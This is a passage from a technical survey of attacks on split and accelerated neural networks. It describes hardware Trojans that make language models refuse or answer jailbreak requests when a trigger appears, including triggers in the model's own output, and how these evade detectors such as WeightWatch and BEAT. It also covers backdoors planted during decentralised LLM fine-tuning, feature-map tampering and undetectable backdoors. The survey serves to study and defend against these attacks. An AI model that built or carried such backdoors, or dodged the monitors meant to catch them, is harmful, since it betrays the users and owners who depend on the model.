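| Llama-2-70B (70 billion) | 96.0 (1.3) | 91.5 (1.3) | 78.2 (10.1) |

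Jailbreaks were the least reliable, probably because the model has to produce a full harmful answer rather than a short fixed phrase. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the attack's success on newer models is unknown.

The trigger can also come from the model's own output. For example, if the trigger is "OpenAI" and a user asks for a recommendation of an AI assistant, the Trojan fires when the model names OpenAI in its answer, even though the prompt contained nothing suspicious. An accelerator processes the prompt and the generated tokens in separate phases, so the circuit can ignore the prompt and react only to generated text. On the refusal task, this version succeeded in 99.7% of cases with Qwen2.5-3B and 99.9% with Llama-2-7B. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B with OpenAI as the trigger, it succeeded in 76% of cases and never fired on closely related names.

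### How well does the language-model attack hide?

WeightWatch did no better than guessing on the new attack, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.54, but perfectly identified a comparable backdoor held entirely in the weights. BEAT, a defence that checks the model's answers, did better. It puts a known harmful request in front of the user's prompt and checks whether the model still refuses it. When the jailbreak began with the first token and BEAT checked the first ten tokens of the answer, it caught at least 93% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on 5% of clean ones. When it checked 32 to 128 tokens, it caught only 47% to 76%, because normal refusals also differ more from one another as they go on. When the jailbreak started 32 tokens later, so that the answer began with a normal refusal, BEAT caught only 5% to 12%.

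An owner could detect the refusal attack without special tools. On Llama-2-70B, the active Trojan raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1.2% to 7.0%. An owner who ran the same 1,000 ordinary prompts on the suspect accelerator and on a trusted computer would see about 58 more refusals from the accelerator. The sentiment and jailbreak attacks changed the answers to ordinary prompts much less.

The hardware results are less convincing than the success rates. Amgain, Paria and colleagues built the Trojan into an FPGA design for a toy language model with 260,000 weights. They confirmed in simulation that the circuit overwrites the right values, but not that this produces the response the attacker wants. The success rates for models with billions of weights must therefore come from software that imitates the circuit.

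The reported size of the circuit is also implausibly small. The design with the Trojan used four more lookup tables than the clean one, out of about 233,000. Comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64 input bits, and each lookup table on this kind of chip takes six, so a single comparison needs at least eleven tables. The design software probably saved some logic elsewhere, since its results vary slightly between runs. The Trojan is probably still a very small part of the chip, but the four-table difference isn't a reliable measure of its size.

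### The two-node problem

Both attacks assume a single accelerator, where a wire can carry the signal from the trigger circuit to the payload. Nobody appears to have tried either attack on a network split across devices, but their designs show what would change.

In the five-node LeNet, HAMLOCK's signal neuron would be in node 1 and the logits in node 5. The owner trusts both nodes. Even an attacker who managed to compromise them would have three other nodes in between. The attacks differ in how many nodes they would need:

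| Attack | Where it recognises the trigger | What it changes | Malicious nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 design | input of one layer | output of the same layer | one |
| HAMLOCK, one neuron | first layer | logits | two |
| HAMLOCK, three neurons | three random layers | logits | up to four |
| Language-model attack | one layer | two or three later layers | one, if it holds all of these layers |

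An attack that needs two particular nodes to be malicious is much less likely to succeed by luck. If each node has an independent 2% chance of being malicious, the chance that both are is 0.04%. If both contain the same supplier's chip, however, the chance could still be 2%. But the supplier wouldn't know which layer each chip will run, so every chip would need both circuits and a way to find out its position in the network.

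#### Linking two malicious nodes

Node 1 could send node 5 a direct message, and one bit per image would be enough. If the nodes process a stream of images, node 1 may be up to four images ahead, so node 5 would have to match each bit to the right image. The owner could block this route by allowing each node to communicate only with its neighbours, or might notice traffic between two devices that do not need to exchange data.

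The signal could also travel inside the feature maps. Suppose node 1 adds a small array s to x₁. The honest nodes 2, 3 and 4 process it along with everything else, and the change in x₄ is approximately

Js

where J is a matrix that describes how x₄ responds to small changes in x₁. Node 5 can read the signal only if Js stands out from the normal differences between images. This is hard to guarantee, because ReLU and pooling discard information and J is different for every image. An attacker who knows layers 2 to 4 could search for a signal that survives, but the backdoor would then leave a trace in every layer. Amgain and colleagues suspect that a trace of this kind is what allowed IBD-PSC and TED to detect DFBA.

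Neighbouring nodes can pass a hidden signal much more easily. Node 4 could hide the signal in the last bit of one number in x₄, and node 5 would receive it unchanged. Compressing the feature maps, as Gholami and colleagues do to save bandwidth, could erase such a small signal. Language models may be more vulnerable to hidden signals between distant nodes, since each transformer block adds its result to a copy of its input. A signal in that copy could pass through several honest nodes.

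#### Doing everything in one node

An attacker can avoid the problem by changing a feature map instead of the logits. The 2018 design does this, and all of its circuitry would fit in node 3. The attacker would still need to know the other layers to design it.

The language-model attack also suits a split network, because it never touches the logits. Llama-2-7B has 32 transformer blocks, so each of four equal nodes would hold eight. If one node held both the trigger layer and the payload layers, it could carry out the whole attack. It could probably also distinguish generated text from the prompt, because a prompt usually arrives as many tokens at once and generated tokens arrive one at a time. But the researchers chose their layers from the complete model and didn't test whether the attack works when all the layers must come from one node.

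A node might not need edited weights to recognise a trigger. When Amgain, Paria and colleagues left Llama-2-7B unedited, their comparisons still detected 97.4% of triggered prompts and fired on 3.5% of ordinary ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, the same approach failed because it fired on every ordinary prompt. If a network behaves like Llama-2-7B in this test, a middle node could combine such a trigger with the replay of a stored feature map described earlier. The attacker would need to observe how the pattern appears at that node, but would not need access to the logits.

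The way the owner divides the network also affects whether one node is enough for an attack. If the owner splits every layer across the nodes, as Apple's software does by default, each node holds part of the first layer and some of the logits, so a single malicious node might be able to run HAMLOCK. With ten digits divided among four nodes, it would hold two or three logits and could force only those digits. In the home ring of Li and colleagues, each device computes several separate groups of layers for every token, so one device could also recognise a trigger in an early group and act in a later one.

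The best evidence that controlling one middle node is enough for a trigger attack comes from an attack during training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a language model with a billion weights into four equal stages, each on its own node, and fine-tuned it on financial conversations. The attacker controlled only the second stage and never saw the prompts or answers as text. The attacker had used a public copy of the original model to prepare malicious weights for this stage, and gradually mixed them in during the joint training. The resulting model answered 94% of unsafe requests that contained the trigger word, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. Further safety training reduced the attack's success rate only to about 60%.

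Although this backdoor is in the weights rather than in a circuit, it shows that four of a model's sixteen layers can link a trigger to a chosen behaviour. A Trojan like that of Warnecke and colleagues could in principle swap such weights into a middle node while the stored copy of the model remains clean. The attacker would need to know the original model and exactly which layers the node holds, as Ersoy and colleagues acknowledge for their own attack.

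Researchers have developed more defences against backdoors planted during split training, although *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) considers verification of the training process weak. In one common arrangement, several clients hold different features of the same examples and send their feature maps to a server that has the labels. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by altering a few of these maps. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) discards feature maps far from the majority, which reduced attack success rates from 43–94% to 2–9%. *ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares each feature map with others of the same class and reduced the rates from 89–95% to 3–8%, but by default it keeps only the more typical half of each class. When several workers train copies of the same stage, *SENTINEL* (2026) would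 check the arrays they pass on, assuming that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious. For jointly fine-tuned language models, *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) has nodes that receive the same set of weight changes compare what they flag as suspicious. All of these defences need many examples or several independent participants to compare. In the five-node LeNet, node 4 receives a single x₃ for each image, and no other node computes the same layer.

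## Altering feature maps without a Trojan

An attacker can leave every node's weights and circuits alone and change only the numbers that pass between them. If node 3 computes x₃ but node 4 receives x₃ + δ, the logits become

f₅(f₄(x₃ + δ))

The added array δ is a feature perturbation. The attacker may be on the network link or run software in node 3. Replacing the whole feature map is also a feature perturbation, since any replacement r equals x₃ + δ with δ = r − x₃.

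A Trojan's payload can do the same arithmetic, as FeSHI's does when it sets values to zero. But a Trojan stays dormant in the device until triggered, while this attacker acts during inference and can choose which images to disturb. An owner who compares node 3's weights with the originals, or examines its chip, will find nothing wrong. However, the attack ends as soon as the attacker loses access.

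### Three ways to disturb a feature map

*StAIn* (2023), which Hasan co-wrote after the work on corrupted weights, is an early study of such attacks in horizontal collaboration. Its attacker controls one node and tries three disturbances:

- Gaussian noise adds a random number from a normal distribution to the values in the feature map.
- A gradient method changes values in the direction that should increase the network's error.
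- Zeroing removes the largest values in the feature map.

The gradient method normally needs the correct label, because the error measures how far the network's answer is from that label. A middle node doesn't have the labels, so the attacker invents them.

Not knowing the later layers is arguably a bigger problem for the attacker than not having labels. An attacker who knew layers 4 and 5 could calculate the network's own answer and alter the feature map to move the output away from it. Without those layers, an attacker in node 3 cannot calculate how a change in x₃ affects the final error, whatever label it uses.

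A little arithmetic shows how much that knowledge is worth. Suppose a feature map has d values, each affects the error with the same slope g, and the attacker changes each value by a small amount ε. If every change goes in the harmful direction, the error grows by

d × ε × g

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is only

√d × ε × g

Layer 20 of VGG19 outputs 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 values, and the square root of that number is about 317. Well-aimed changes to these values can therefore do as much harm as random changes about 300 times larger. Changes based on a gradient unrelated to the real error lose this advantage.

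An attacker can zero the largest values in a feature map without computing a gradient. These are the same values that the compression of Gholami and colleagues keeps. Their classifier still worked with only about a tenth of each feature map, so the largest values must hold much of the information that the later layers use. Attacking them would probably take fewer zeros than FeSHI needs.

*StAIn* reports an average accuracy drop of 62% across its attacks and networks, which include the image classifier VGG16. That average depends heavily on the attack strengths the researchers chose, because strong enough noise reduces any network to guessing. In *Detection and Mitigation of Subtle Feature-map Attacks in Pseudo Parallel Collaborative CNN*, Patel, Hasan and Rahman (2024) turned to subtler changes by untrusted devices, which are the harder test of whether an attacker with part of a model is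 dangerous.

### Is noise worse in a feature map than in an image?

*StAIn* also claims that noise in feature maps can be more damaging than noise in images. Testing this requires a definition of equal noise, and using the same noise setting for both is not enough because their values can differ greatly in scale. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 1, while the first-layer outputs of FeSHI's LeNet had a standard deviation of about 149. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would ruin the image, but it is only about 0.3% of the standard deviation of those outputs. In a network whose feature values are mostly below 0.1, the same noise would overwhelm them.

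The scale of a feature map is partly arbitrary. Take two layers with ReLU between them, multiply the weights and biases of the first by 10, and divide the weights of the second, W, by 10. The network gives exactly the same answers as before. But if noise n now enters between the layers, the second one computes

(W/10)(10x + n) = Wx + Wn/10

so the noise has a tenth of its former effect. The claim could be true of one copy of a network and false of another that classifies every image identically. A fair comparison would fix the ratio between the spread of the noise and the spread of the values it disturbs.

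The largest set of measurements suggests the opposite of *StAIn*'s result. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, ran ten attacks on images and on feature maps, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of pictures the networks misclassified after a gradient attack with full knowledge of the model. In each row, the same limit on the size of the change applies to pixels and feature values.

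| Network and limit | Image | First feature map | Third feature map | Fifth feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |

Attacks on feature maps were even less successful without knowledge of the model. For VGG16 at the limit of 0.015, an attack that uses only the network's final scores succeeded on 98.8% of images, but on 22.1% of first feature maps and 4.5% of fifth feature maps.

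These results have the same weakness as the claim they contradict, because 0.015 may be a much smaller disturbance for a feature map than for an image. A smaller experiment by Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, which used the same method to attack a simple digit classifier, shows how much this could matter. At a limit of 0.05, accuracy fell to 78.6% when they changed the image and to 88.6% when they changed the second feature map. At 0.10, it fell to 1.2% and 20.6%. But if the feature values spread twice as widely as the pixels, the fair comparison would be 0.05 for the image (78.6% accuracy) against 0.10 for the feature map (20.6%), and the attack on the feature map would be far more damaging.

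The paper also offers a proof that attacks on feature maps are weaker, but the result comes largely from how it measures distortion. For an attack on a feature map, distortion is all the information about the correct label that is missing afterwards. For an attack on the image, it is only the information lost between the altered image and the feature map, so the loss from altering the image itself doesn't count. By definition, then, when both attacks have "the same distortion", the image attack has done at least as much damage.

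The original claim was about random noise, which seems fairly harmless in at least one deep layer. In their VGG19 tests, Yousefi and Debroy also tried the extreme case of adding bursts of noise to half of all feature maps. Overall accuracy fell by 8.29 percentage points, or roughly 17 points on the affected half. This doesn't settle the comparison either, because they didn't add matching noise to the images. Noise in a feature map can be worse than noise in an image for some networks and settings, but none of this evidence supports a general rule.

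### AdVAR-DNN: a generator of false feature maps

An attacker can send a feature map that looks normal but belongs to something else, instead of adding noise. *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) presents such an attack on a network split between a small device and an edge server. Neither machine is compromised. The attacker is on the link between them and doesn't know the model or where it is split.

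The attack uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that work in opposite directions. The encoder squeezes a feature map into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder turns a code back into a feature map. The attack has four steps:

1. Record feature maps as they cross the link, and train the autoencoder on them.
2. When a new feature map arrives, calculate its code z₀ and take the code z₁ of another example.
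3. Mix the two as (1 − α)z₀ + αz₁, where α is the strength of the attack, from 0 to 1.
4. Decode the mixture and send the result to the server.

Yousefi and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 50,000 recorded feature maps, but using more than about 2,000 hardly raised the server's confidence in its wrong answers. At 4 bytes per value, 2,000 feature maps from layer 20 of VGG19 take about 800 megabytes, which fits on a laptop. The autoencoder for that layer is less portable because its two largest layers have about 100 million weights each, and the attacker has to run it before the feature map reaches the next node.

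Attackers can sort recorded feature maps into groups to find out what they have recorded. The silhouette score measures how well the groups separate, from about 0 for overlapping groups to 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.88 for separating feature maps of VGG19 from those of MobileNet, 0.76 for separating two layers of VGG19, and only about 0.25 for separating image classes. This attacker can therefore recognise the network's traffic but can't easily choose which wrong answer the network gives.

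The researchers tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives percent accuracy for some of the cuts they tried. At strength 0, the feature map passes through the autoencoder without deliberate change.

| Network and cut | No attack | Strength 0 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 78.0 | 41.0 | 0 |
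| VGG19, layer 12 | 82.2 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 82.2 | 50.1 | 42.5 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 0 |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 69.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 69.4 | 15.5 | 0 |

Much of the damage comes from the autoencoder itself. For MobileNet split at layer 20, just encoding and decoding the feature maps reduced accuracy from 69.4% to 2%. Yousefi and Debroy later published an attack success rate of 97.12% for this case at strength 0, which equals this relative drop in accuracy. Their success rates therefore include errors that the autoencoder's poor reconstruction would cause without any attack.

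The attack worked as intended at layer 20 of VGG19, where the copies were good. Accuracy stayed at 78% at strength 0 and fell to zero at full strength, where the server's average confidence was almost 99%. In one example, the server classified a picture of an orchid as a skyscraper with 96% confidence. MobileNet's confidence stayed low throughout, so a server that rejects uncertain answers would stop many of the attacks on MobileNet.

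The near-zero accuracies at full strength are unsurprising, because at α = 1 nothing of the original image remains in the code and the server in effect classifies another picture. If that picture is drawn at random from 100 equally common classes, its class matches the original's 1% of the time. Replaying a stored feature map would have the same effect without an autoencoder. The generator is more useful at intermediate strengths. At α = 0.6, attacks on layers 18 and 20 of VGG19 already succeeded almost every time. The 42.5% accuracy for layer 16 at α = 1 is hard to explain, since a feature map made entirely from another image should not give the right answer that often.

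Yousefi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers are more vulnerable, while Zhang, Abdi and colleagues conclude the opposite. Their attacks have different limits. The gradient attacks are limited to slight changes in each feature map, and a slight change made late has fewer layers left in which to grow. AdVAR-DNN can replace the feature map completely, so its success depends on how well the autoencoder imitates a layer's output, and the autoencoder imitated late layers better. An owner choosing where to cut a network can't rely on either result alone, because an attacker on the link can make a change of any size unless someone checks the size.

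### Learning from feature maps without changing them

An attacker can exploit feature maps just by reading them. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, used intercepted feature maps to build an imitation of the network, then used the imitation to design misleading images. Their attacker can't see the weights in either half, but can submit images and record the resulting feature maps. The final attack changes the image, so both halves of the network receive and process data normally.

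The first obstacle is that a feature map crosses the link as one long list of numbers, without its height, width or number of channels. Neighbouring values in a feature map tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of numbers in the list varied together over many images. The resulting grid has a pattern that repeats at intervals equal to the map's width. With 512 recordings, they found the correct width in every case they tried. For square images, the height equals the width, and dividing the length of the list by their product gives the number of channels.

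The attacker then takes a known architecture, adds layers so that its middle output has the same shape as the intercepted feature maps, and trains it to match those maps and, where available, the final answers. Rossolini and colleagues trained a VGG16 imitation on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They then altered images by changing each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. When the target was a ResNet56, 61% of the altered images fooled it if the imitation was trained on final answers alone, and 96% if it was also trained on feature maps.

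A second test used photographs of house numbers, a task closer to that of the digit reader in the running example. Against a VGG16 target, the attack succeeded 69% of the time without feature maps, 86% with those from the first block of layers, and 94% with those from the third. The attacker has to guess roughly where the owner cut the network, because feature maps made the attack worse than using none when the target's cut was deep and the imitation's was very shallow. But the attacker can train several imitations on the same recordings and keep the one that classifies ordinary images best. That imitation usually also produced the images that fooled the target most often.

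In the LeNet example, an attacker in node 3 could collect matching pairs of images and feature maps by holding known digits up to the camera.

Such pairs also threaten privacy. The attack in *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) trains on fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and feature maps, less than 0.32% of ImageNet, and learns to reconstruct the original images from feature maps. In the paper, the attacker could be someone who intercepts the data or a cloud operator who inspects what the server receives.

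### Filters between the nodes

*StAIn* proposes placing filters between the nodes as a defence. Each filter tries to remove the disturbance from the incoming feature map before passing it to the next layer. This can restore some of the lost accuracy, but it delays every image, including those that nobody has attacked. If each filter took 5 milliseconds, protecting all four links in the LeNet chain would add 20 milliseconds per image.

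A filter of this kind can smooth out moderate noise, but it can't restore lost information, so it won't help if node 3 sends a constant array. It also won't help against a replayed feature map, which has no added noise to remove. Someone other than the attacker has to run the filter, but the filter for x₃ would be in node 4, which the owner doesn't trust either.

Designers often add a narrow layer before the point where the network is split, to reduce the amount of data sent. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues found that this layer also made attacks on the feature map harder. In ResNet152, a layer with 12 channels reduced the attacks' success and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.3% to 77.5%. Narrowing it to 3 channels cut accuracy to 70.0% and mostly made the network easier to attack than with 12 channels.

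Other defences reject suspicious feature maps instead of repairing them. Yousefi and Debroy trained an autoencoder on normal feature maps and flagged those that it reconstructed badly or that had unusual latent codes. Without noise, a simple version caught 94.5% of AdVAR-DNN's feature maps and falsely flagged 0.4% of normal ones, but noise on the link raised the false alarm rate to 30.1%. The later layers can tolerate noise that the detector flags as an attack.

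The detector became more robust to noise when it also used statistics that a few extreme values hardly affect. At layer 20 of VGG19, its AUC was then 0.82 to 0.86 in moderate noise, but only 0.47 to 0.69 in extreme noise. Each check took about 13 milliseconds on a server with a graphics card. Noise may be less of a problem in practice, because ordinary digital links discard damaged packets and resend them, but noise from the device's own sensor or hardware would remain.

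### What encrypting the link stops

AdVAR-DNN works only if an outsider can read and change the data sent over the link. Yousefi and colleagues argue that encryption is barely practical on small devices because of the energy it uses and the delay it adds, but they don't measure either. The later paper by Yousefi and Debroy describes homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation as too demanding. These methods let machines compute on data they cannot read, which is much harder than protecting data sent between two honest machines.

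Ordinary link encryption should add little delay on many edge nodes. A feature map from layer 20 of VGG19 is about 400 kilobytes, which takes about 160 milliseconds to send at 20 megabits per second. A processor that encrypts 20 megabytes per second would add 20 milliseconds, and compressing the feature map would shorten both times.

Encryption has to come with authentication. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the feature map. An attacker who knows the number format could flip exponent bits and multiply or divide values by thousands without being able to read them. Authentication adds a short code that depends on the whole message and a secret key. If anyone changes the message, the code no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. Common protocols such as TLS, which protects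 web traffic, provide both encryption and authentication.

With both in place, an outsider on the link can still delay or block messages and observe their size and timing, but can't read or alter the feature maps. Neither affects attackers in other positions.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Does authenticated encryption stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| False feature maps, as in AdVAR-DNN | on the link | yes |
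| Noise, zeroing or replay | inside a node | no |
| Imitation of the network from feature maps | on the link | yes, unless the key leaks |
| Imitation of the network from feature maps | a legitimate user of the service | no |
| Rebuilding the input picture | the server that receives the feature map | no |

As with replay, encryption does little against the attackers in *StAIn*, because a malicious node 3 sends its false x₃ with a valid code.

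Rossolini and colleagues describe two more ways around an encrypted link. In the first, the device keeps the model in a protected area of its processor, but the attacker steals the encryption key through a side channel, an unintended leak through something like timing. Such leaks are often slow, but a typical key is only 32 bytes, while the weights of VGG16 take more than 500 megabytes, so an attacker could obtain the key long before the model. In the second, a company offers the split network as a service and the attacker is a paying customer. The first half of the network runs on the customer's own device, where the feature maps are available before encryption.

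## How Trojans differ from altered inputs

A wrong digit at node 5 could come from an altered image, an altered feature map or a Trojan, and the owner may not be able to tell which from the digit alone. The difference matters because much of the research on protecting image classifiers deals only with altered images.

### Three attacks on one formula

Divide the five-node LeNet after node 3. Let h be its first three layers and g its last two, so that the network computes g(h(x)) for an image x. The attacks then look like this:

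- An input attack produces g(h(x + d)), where d is a small change to the image.
- A feature attack produces g(h(x) + e), where e is a change to the feature map x₃.
- A Trojan in node 1, 2 or 3 produces g(h′(x)), where h′ equals h until the trigger fires. A Trojan in node 4 or 5 replaces g with g′ instead.

If a small d makes an unmodified network give a wrong answer, x + d is an adversarial example.

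| | Input attack | Feature attack | Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the image | the numbers between two nodes | the function a node computes |
| Access needed | the scene or the image file, and usually some knowledge of the model | the link, or software on a node | the design, manufacture or configuration of a node |
| Effort per input | often a new calculation | a new array or a stored one | none, except showing the trigger if there is one to show |
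| Persistence | as long as the altered object or file exists | until the attacker loses access | until the owner replaces the chip or reloads the bitstream |
| Control of timing | the attacker picks the image | the attacker picks the moment | depends on the trigger |
| Main defences | robust training, proofs of robustness | authenticated links, checks on feature maps | inspection, testing, repeating the computation |

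An input attack can take considerable effort for each image, whereas a Trojan's designer does the work once. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, used a standard attack that refines the change to each image in up to 100 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network.

### What a robustness guarantee covers

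*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes one way to prove mathematically that small changes to an image can't alter a network's answer. For a given image, the method encloses the outputs of every image that differs from it by at most ε per pixel in a larger, simpler set. If every point in that set has the same class, no image within the limit is an adversarial example. On handwritten digits, the method produced a classifier with a proven error rate below 5.8% for any changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

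Suppose the five-node LeNet had this guarantee. It would not cover a compromised node, for the following reason:

1. The guarantee means that g gives the right answer for every feature map h(x + d) with d no larger than ε.
2. A compromised node can send a feature map that no such d produces.
3. So the guarantee leaves open what g will answer for that feature map.

The first premise is little more than the definition of the guarantee. The second is easy to satisfy. LeNet's first layer turns the 784 pixels of a digit image into 3,456 numbers, so the feature maps that images can produce fill at most a 784-dimensional part of a 3,456-dimensional space. Almost any array that a malicious node 1 made up would lie outside that part. Later layers output fewer numbers, but images close to x can still produce only a small share of the possible arrays.

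The conclusion is modest, since g might still answer correctly. Kumari and colleagues tested how often it does by attacking the inner layers of networks that had gone through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training images. They limited the changes at each layer in proportion to how far adversarial images shift that layer's values, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing pixels with feature values. The part of the network after the attacked layer was generally less robust than the whole network, though robustness improved again in the last layers.

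Kumari and colleagues explain this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change. If h and g have constants L_h and L_g, the constant of the whole network is at most

L_h × L_g

so two robust halves make a robust whole. The reverse does not follow. Suppose h(x) = (x, x) and

g(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + 100(z₁ − z₂)

An honest h always sends two equal numbers, so their difference is zero and the network returns x. Changing x by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01, but if a node adds 0.01 to z₁ alone, the output changes by 1.01. Changing x cannot expose this weakness because it cannot make the two numbers differ.

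Training can reduce the problem. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on altered feature maps as well as altered images. On small colour photographs, this raised accuracy under an image attack to 53.8%, compared with 47.1% for the same amount of ordinary adversarial training. It also made most of the partial networks more robust. Asif and colleagues reject adversarial training for horizontal collaboration because nobody can predict which layer an attacker will choose. The fine-tuning results weaken that objection, since training at one layer also helped at others. But such training prepares a network only for changes up to a certain size, and a malicious node can make larger ones.

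### A network with two neurons

Let the input x be a single number between −3 and 3. Node A computes

h(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x))

and node B answers class 1 if the two values add up to more than 4, and class 0 otherwise.

| Event | Node B receives | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest node, x = 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | class 0 |
| input attack changes x from 2 to 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | class 0 |
| input attack changes x from 2 to −3 | (0, 3) | 3 | class 0 |
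| node A sends a false pair | (3, 3) | 6 | class 1 |

One of the two values an honest node sends is always zero, so their sum equals the distance of x from zero and never exceeds 3. No legal input reaches class 1, which makes the network perfectly robust to changes in x. Node A can still get class 1 by sending (3, 3), a pair an honest node never sends. A check on the range of each value would accept this pair, because an honest node sends a 3 in the first position when x = 3 and in the second when x = −3.

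Some verifiers, the programs that try to prove robustness, would fail on this network. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number. It gets 0 to 3 for both outputs and therefore 0 to 6 for their sum, so it can't rule out class 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes methods that reduce such overestimates by tracking formulas instead of ranges.

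A cruder proof can protect against more false feature maps. If class 1 required a sum above 7, interval arithmetic would succeed, and its proof would cover every pair of values from 0 to 3, including (3, 3). It would not cover (4, 4), which node A could send just as easily.

The example is artificial because no input gives class 1 when node A computes correctly. Suppose instead that class 1 requires a sum above 2. For x = 0.5 the answer is class 0, and changing x by up to 1 cannot alter it. Node A can still produce class 1 by sending (2.5, 0), the correct output for x = 2.5. A check for impossible combinations would not catch this pair, or a replayed feature map in a larger network.

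### Proofs about a different computation

A proof of robustness also assumes that the device does the arithmetic it describes. Verifiers model exact arithmetic, but processors round, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues showed that someone who can alter a network's weights can exploit this difference without touching the hardware.

They added a neuron to a digit classifier that computes

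2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1, but a processor working with 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0 because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. A network tested by Szász and colleagues used this result as a switch, so changing the precision changed its accuracy between 98.11% and 0.11%. A second version responded to the order of additions. On one graphics card, it scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none detected the precision-based switch.

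In a split network, each node may round and add numbers differently, so the owner would need a proof that holds for all the devices. A triggered Trojan departs much further from the proven computation than these differences do, because h′ can then be any function that fits in the circuit.

### Is a sticker an input attack?

HAMLOCK needs both a sticker in the image and a malicious chip. The owner could distinguish it from an adversarial example, which alters only the input, by running the same image, sticker included, through an unmodified copy of the network. An adversarial example fools the copy too, but HAMLOCK's sticker almost never does, as Amgain and colleagues found when they ran the model without the malicious chip. Even if no sticker of 3 × 3 pixels changes the model's answer, a device with the malicious chip would still give wrong answers.

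A Trojan triggered by a counter needs no change to the image at all.

The copy has to use the weights that the owner originally approved. If those weights already contain a training-data backdoor, the copy will make the same mistake, and the test result will look like an ordinary weakness to altered images.

### A single wrong answer

Suppose a network with a Trojan answers 8 for an image of a 3. The same network without the Trojan would probably also have answered 8 if the image had been slightly different. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites a geometric reason. In a space of d dimensions, a random point is very likely to lie within a distance of roughly √d of the boundary between classes, whatever the classifier. An attacker who wants only one wrong answer may therefore gain nothing from a Trojan that they couldn't get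 by altering the input.

That is true of the attacks' results, but it leaves out their causes. If the owner has saved the image and a Trojan-free copy of the network classifies it as a 3, a change to the image can't explain the 8. If the owner saved only the answer, they can't tell whether a Trojan or an altered image caused it.

The objection also fails for networks with some outputs that no legal input can produce. In the two-neuron network with a threshold of 4, no legal input has the same effect as sending (3, 3).

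### A Trojan in the camera

A Trojan in a camera's image processor could add a sticker to a picture or send yesterday's picture again. All five LeNet nodes would then compute exactly what they should. This is an input attack if only the nodes are considered, but a Trojan if the camera is included, because the scene has not changed and the malicious logic stays in the device.

Both descriptions are correct because they place the start of the system at different points. If s is the camera's processing, the full computation is g(h(s(scene))), and the Trojan has replaced s. A guarantee for small input changes covers this Trojan as long as it changes each pixel by no more than ε, but gives no protection if the Trojan substitutes yesterday's picture for the current one.

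A false output from any node in the chain can likewise be treated as an altered input to the layers that follow. For example, x₃ is the input to node 4, so a false x₃ from node 3 is an input attack on the last two layers. An owner could in principle prove that those layers tolerate small changes to x₃, but node 3 could make larger ones.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The distinction is hardest to draw when someone plants a weakness during training that resembles an ordinary adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant which few digits of the application to change so that the model approves the loan.

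Formally, such a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains the model and produces the key. The second takes the key and any input x, and returns a nearby input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. In the black-box version of this definition, the examiner can only submit inputs and see outputs, while in the white-box version the examiner also sees every weight and all the training data (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

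Goldwasser and colleagues build the black-box version using digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The attacker treats one part of the input as the message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as its signature. A checker inside the model changes the answer whenever the signature is valid. A tester without the secret key can't find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. However, someone who reads the weights can easily find the checker, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026).

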